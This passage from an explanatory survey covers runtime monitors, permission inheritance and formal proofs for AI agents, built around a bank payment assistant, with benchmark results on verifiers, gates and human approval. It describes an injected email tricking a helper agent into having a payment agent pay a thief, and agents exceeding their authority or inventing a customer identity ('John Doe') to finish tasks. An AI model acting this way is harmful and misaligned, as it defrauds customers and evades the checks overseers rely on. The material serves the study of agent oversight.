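ActPlane enforces this by having each helper inherit all its parent's rules. A helper can add restrictions but cannot remove or weaken an inherited rule, and the kernel checks every change. An addition can also loosen a rule if that rule has an exception. For example, R1 forbids transfers above 500 unless the customer has confirmed. If a helper could add its own definition of "confirmed", it would gain permissions without deleting anything. ActPlane therefore rejects additions that would satisfy an inherited rule's exception.

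Two problems remain even if every handover obeys the formula:

- **Shared limits.** Two helpers may each transfer 600 and together exceed a cap of 1,000. The monitor has to check both against one common trace.
- **Borrowed authority.** A planted email may deceive a helper that can only read the inbox, which then asks the payment agent to pay the thief. The payment agent acts within its own permissions. Palumbo and colleagues include this attack in their threat model, and FORGE's graph can connect the payment to the email. The bank could also allow a requested call only if both the agent that asks and the agent that acts have permission for it.

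Labels can also be lost when one program hands over to another. When an agent has accumulated so many labels that it can hardly do anything, Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh program without them. For R3, which forbids email text from determining the payee, this is safe only if the new program receives nothing derived from the emails.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether mathematical guarantees for AI are realistic. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for instance that serious harm will occur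 in fewer than one in a million cases.

Critics reply that nobody can model the world well enough. A proof is only as reliable as its model, and there is no precise model of how a person will react to a message or how a new chemical will affect the body. Supporters answer that a model can allow for uncertainty and be limited to one area of use, and that AI can help build it.

A boundary on software calls avoids most of this dispute. The rule "No transfer above 500 without confirmation" refers to an amount, a call and a recorded confirmation, all of which exist inside computers that the bank controls. Proving the theorem does not require predicting what people or the AI will do.

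The objection still applies to some of the premises. "True description" is a small world model, because it describes what a tool does. The bank can write this model down completely for a transfer within its own ledger. But the critics are right about tools that run arbitrary commands or send messages to people, because their effects are open-ended. "Authentic history" has a similar limit. The monitor can verify that somebody pressed "confirm" on the customer's phone, but not that the customer was holding it.

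The critics' argument applies in full to claims about harm. Suppose the plumber is a fraud who takes the money and never turns up. The payment may satisfy R1, R2 and R3, but the customer has still lost 180. To prove that such losses cannot happen, the bank would need a model of how plumbers behave. The theorem can guarantee that the assistant stays within its permissions, but showing whether those permissions keep the customer safe requires other evidence.

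### Have AI-written proofs changed the cost?

Until recently, proofs about software took so much work that few people attempted them. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, needed nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, according to *PROMISE* (2026). The human effort required has fallen sharply since 2025, because language models can now write most of a proof and a proof assistant can check the result.

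De Moura describes a project in which a researcher used Claude to verify part of the programming language Move. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, while the researcher still came up with new proof strategies.

By autumn 2026, language models were writing proofs at a much larger scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. The following month, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents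 had verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, with more than three million lines of proof.

Verifying a whole kernel this way would still be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. This rough figure multiplies the number of goals by another system's average price of $12.60 per problem, and the paper's purpose is to reduce that price.

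Nobody can read 180 million lines, so confidence in such a proof depends on the program that checks it and on the statement being proved. A soundness bug in the checker can let a false proof through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions one such bug in Lean and advises readers to run some tests before they trust AI-generated Lean code. De Moura lists several safeguards. A reader can have Lean print the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes a model that has assumed what it was meant to prove. For stronger assurance, several independently written checkers can examine the same proof.

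The statement is the greater worry, because no checker can verify that it is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and models and choosing assumptions. So for the bank, proving the monitor's code is probably now the easy part. In 2024, the Lean model of Cedar's policy engine and validator had fewer than 1,700 lines, and a monitor for three rules could be smaller. Most of the remaining work is finding every way money can leave an account and stating exactly what each payment tool does.

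## What do runtime checks cost, and how much harm do they prevent?

A proof can show that a monitor enforces its rules, but not whether the agent still gets its work done. In published tests, agents have sometimes completed fewer tasks with a monitor and sometimes more. Much of the remaining risk lies with the person to whom the monitor refers cases that its rules can't settle.

### Five measures

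- **Unsafe actions blocked:** the share of forbidden calls that the monitor stops.
- **Legitimate actions blocked:** the share of permitted calls that it stops by mistake.
- **Tasks completed:** the share of tasks that end with the right result, even if the agent broke a rule on the way.
- **Safe completions:** the share of tasks that end with the right result and no broken rule.
- **Delay per call:** the time the check adds.

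A monitor can block most unsafe actions even when few sessions end in a safe completion. Suppose 100 customers each ask the bank assistant to pay a bill, and the bank has a faulty monitor for rule R2, which allows payments only to accounts that an earlier lookup returned. In 10 sessions the assistant does the lookup, but in 6 of them the monitor misreads the result and blocks the payment. In each of the other 90, the assistant skips the lookup and tries to pay ten times. The monitor blocks all ten attempts in 40 of these sessions. In the other 50, it blocks the first nine and lets the last one through, and 20 of those payments happen to reach the right payee.

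| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions blocked | 850 of 900 | 94% |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Tasks completed | 24 of 100 | 24% |
| Safe completions | 4 of 100 | 4% |

The 94% overstates how well the monitor worked because every repeated attempt counts as another success. The 4% alone doesn't measure the harm the monitor did, because only 10 sessions would have been completed safely without it. The monitor reduced the number of safe completions by 6 and the number of sessions with a forbidden payment from 90 to 50.

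### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, report real results that look much like this. They ran two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, three times each. They compared three designs:

- An ordinary agent, whose calls run immediately.
- Triad, in which the same model plans, writes the call and then reviews it, using a different prompt for each role. If the reviewer, called the verifier, rejects a call, the agent can revise it. After three rejections in a turn, the last version goes ahead anyway.
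- Triad-Safety, which adds the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt.

The verifier is therefore a language model, not a formal monitor. Afterwards, a separate program searched the logs for violations, such as changing an order before identifying the customer, acting without confirmation, or using an invented identifier.

| Model and tasks | Ordinary agent: completed | Ordinary agent: completed safely | Triad-Safety: completed | Triad-Safety: completed safely |
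|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposed calls that broke a rule, but almost no task ended both correctly and safely. Because of the extra reviewing, agents with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as agents without one.

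Safe completions were close to zero for the ordinary agent, and they were the same or slightly higher with Triad-Safety in all four settings, so these results do not show that blocking reduces them. The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues nevertheless lists "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate) among the field's main claims.

Sah and colleagues attribute most of the violations to invented identifiers. In one shop task, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task in a stranger's name. This example comes from the ordinary agent, which had no verifier to block it, so it doesn't fit Dantas and colleagues' interpretation of such cases as agents looking for another unsafe route after a block.

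The verifier was also unlikely to stop this because its prompt told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, an instruction that also covers searches under a made-up name. The 94.1% presumably excludes such calls, since nearly every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed in the shop contained a violation that got through.

Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a deterministic check that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. The check applies R2 to all identifiers, and it would also have to accept details the customer typed in.

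### Better feedback and stronger models

More chances to recover made little difference. In a separate series of runs with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, completion rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30, and did not rise further with up to 80. Only 28 sessions reached the limit of three rejections. In those, the verifier returned the same reason each time, and only one session succeeded.

Sah and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the agents could not find a permitted alternative after a refusal. Among sessions with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when there were no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% succeeded when there were only rejections. So the models failed most tasks even without a rejection, and a rejection made failure only slightly more likely. Tool errors did more harm, and only 7.7% of sessions with both rejections and tool errors succeeded.

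Deterministic checks have done better. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where tools carry out many changes that the written policy forbids. In 78% of the failures with a cheap model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. They wrote four short programs, called gates, that read the database before a change and either allow it or return a reason for refusing.

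| Agent | Tasks completed without gates | Tasks completed with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Blocking can raise completion here because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong final state, which makes the task fail. The gates also made the cheap model more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8.0% to 26.0%. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because the researchers did not repeat it and its error range is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

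Nearly all the gain came from a single gate, which stops cancellations that the policy does not allow. In the researchers' audit, it blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted way to finish. Gates did not improve results on τ²-bench's shop tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules.

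Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy but tested them on the same tasks used during development, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. They also did not compare refusals with and without a reason, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from giving the reason. If a gate crashed, the call went ahead, but a bank would want it blocked.

Results from Agent-C, the solver-based system, are the clearest sign that stronger models can complete more tasks safely under runtime enforcement. Kamath and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 safely completed 80.5% of shop tasks with Agent-C, while GPT-OSS-20B safely completed 0.6% with Triad-Safety. The two studies used different rules and audits, so this is not a clean comparison, but the gap is far too large to treat "under 5%" as a general property of runtime enforcement.

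Dantas and colleagues say that no independent study has reproduced the figures in *The Verifier Tax*. They cite two other benchmarks in which agents complete many more tasks than they complete safely. One did not involve a monitor that blocks actions, and in the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

### Predicting danger in a household

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that intervenes before an agent breaks a rule. For example, the paper's household agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini in a simulator, must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The monitor represents each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on or the agent is in the kitchen. From 30 recorded runs of a task, it estimates how often each combination of facts leads to another. It then calculates the probability that the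 current run will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

| Response when the probability falls below 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent and let it change its plan | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the agent reduced the share of unsafe runs from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37%. The agent's completion rate fell to 80.4% of its earlier level. Dantas and colleagues mistakenly report 80.4% as the completion rate itself.

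The two figures in the first row add up to 100%, so the researchers apparently counted each run as either unsafe or completed. If so, the warnings prevented about 27 unsafe runs in every 100, but also about 12 safe completions. That trade-off is worthwhile if an unsafe run could cause a house fire and a lost completion only means a late dinner. Stopping the agent outright prevented 38 unsafe runs, but also 49 completions.

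ProbGuard's probabilities are estimates without a formal guarantee. By the researchers' own analysis, certifying them for household tasks would take at least 530 recorded runs, not 30. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the threshold. When Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tried ProbGuard on simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms, 0.5 raised them in 75% of safe cases, and 0.7 raised them in all safe cases. The estimates also depend on future runs resembling past ones, which is a poor assumption when an attacker is trying something new.

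### How certain is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from their 38 studies using GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels from High to Very Low. They started each claim at High and lowered it one level for each of these faults they found: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, narrow or artificial test conditions, and too little data.

Seven claims were rated Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Each lost one level for weak studies, one for narrow conditions and one for too little data, since it rests on only one or two studies. The seven include the claims about the verifier tax and ProbGuard's early warnings, and the claim that temporal rules achieve 100% compliance. Only two claims were rated Moderate, and neither is about monitors. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety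 benchmark, and the other is that language models usually write temporal formulas with correct syntax.

Agent-C's 100% compliance follows from a proof, which more test runs would not strengthen. The low grade reflects the need for more evidence on whether the result carries over to real tools and other policies, and on how much work the agent still gets done.

The review also has weaknesses. A single researcher did the main screening, the search lasted ten days, and the team kept no records of individual screening decisions. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, ten of which were available before the original search. They also agreed that three of the studies in the review did not meet the inclusion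 criteria.

The grading was also lenient. Observational studies normally start at Low under GRADE, and the two claims rated Moderate would also have ended at Very Low if they had started there.

### When the monitor asks a person

R1 leaves transfers above 500 to the customer, and many systems likewise defer to a person when their rules don't settle a case. The best data on how people respond come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* was 93%.

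Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in an alternative to constant prompts, but neither fact easily explains the decline during a session.

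Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

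Anthropic responded by handing most of these decisions to a classifier. It made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide again.

In an earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. R1 avoids this problem by requiring confirmation of the specific transfer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

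Letting people write their own rules does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Another group, who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, blocked about 40%.

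The rules were not too permissive, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140. But participants then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead had a person's approval. Some of these approvals were sensible. For example, everyone who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 15 of 23 also let it read their recent bank transactions. Participants were not assigned to groups entirely at random, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules.

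For a bank, the customer's attention affects how much protection the whole system gives. If the monitor blocks a share b of attacks outright and refers a share q to the customer, who refuses a share c of those, then the share stopped is

b + q·c.

If b = 60% and q = 40%, the total would be 84% with a customer as careful as Yan's first group and 65% with one who behaved like Anthropic's testers. Test results that assume a careful reviewer therefore overstate the protection a tired one would give.

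Asking for approval less often may help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests approvals tied to the exact effect of an action. Its agents completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task, but simulated approvers answered the requests. R1 involves the same tradeoff, since lowering its limit from 500 to 50 would catch smaller thefts but also train customers to tap "confirm".

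*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against learning from these answers, because repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. A bank would be doing this if, for example, it stopped asking about a payee whom the customer had approved ten times.

### How long the checks take

Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found a delay reported in milliseconds only for AgentSpec, though the current version of *ProbGuard* reports delays too. The following figures come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences between them mean much.

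| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| MonPoly, temporal rules | About 0.04 milliseconds per event |
| VeriMon, temporal rules with a proved algorithm | About 0.25 milliseconds per event |
| FORGE, Datalog rules over a graph | Under 1 millisecond (median) |
| AgenticRei, permissions and duties | Under 10 milliseconds |
| ProbGuard in the household, with probabilities calculated in advance | 5 to 50 milliseconds |
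| ProbGuard in the household, with probabilities calculated on the spot | About 430 milliseconds |
| A person approving each action in Yan's study | About 8 seconds |

All but the last of these delays are short compared with the time a language model takes to write a call, so speed is no reason to choose simple rules about single calls over rules about the whole session.

Less is known about the delay from solvers that run during a session. Cedar's average of 75.1 milliseconds per question is for checks before deployment, and Dantas and colleagues found no measurement of Agent-C's delay. Solvers can take far longer on some formulas than on others. A bank that used one for live payments would need to set a time limit, and to block the payment or ask the customer if the solver exceeded it.
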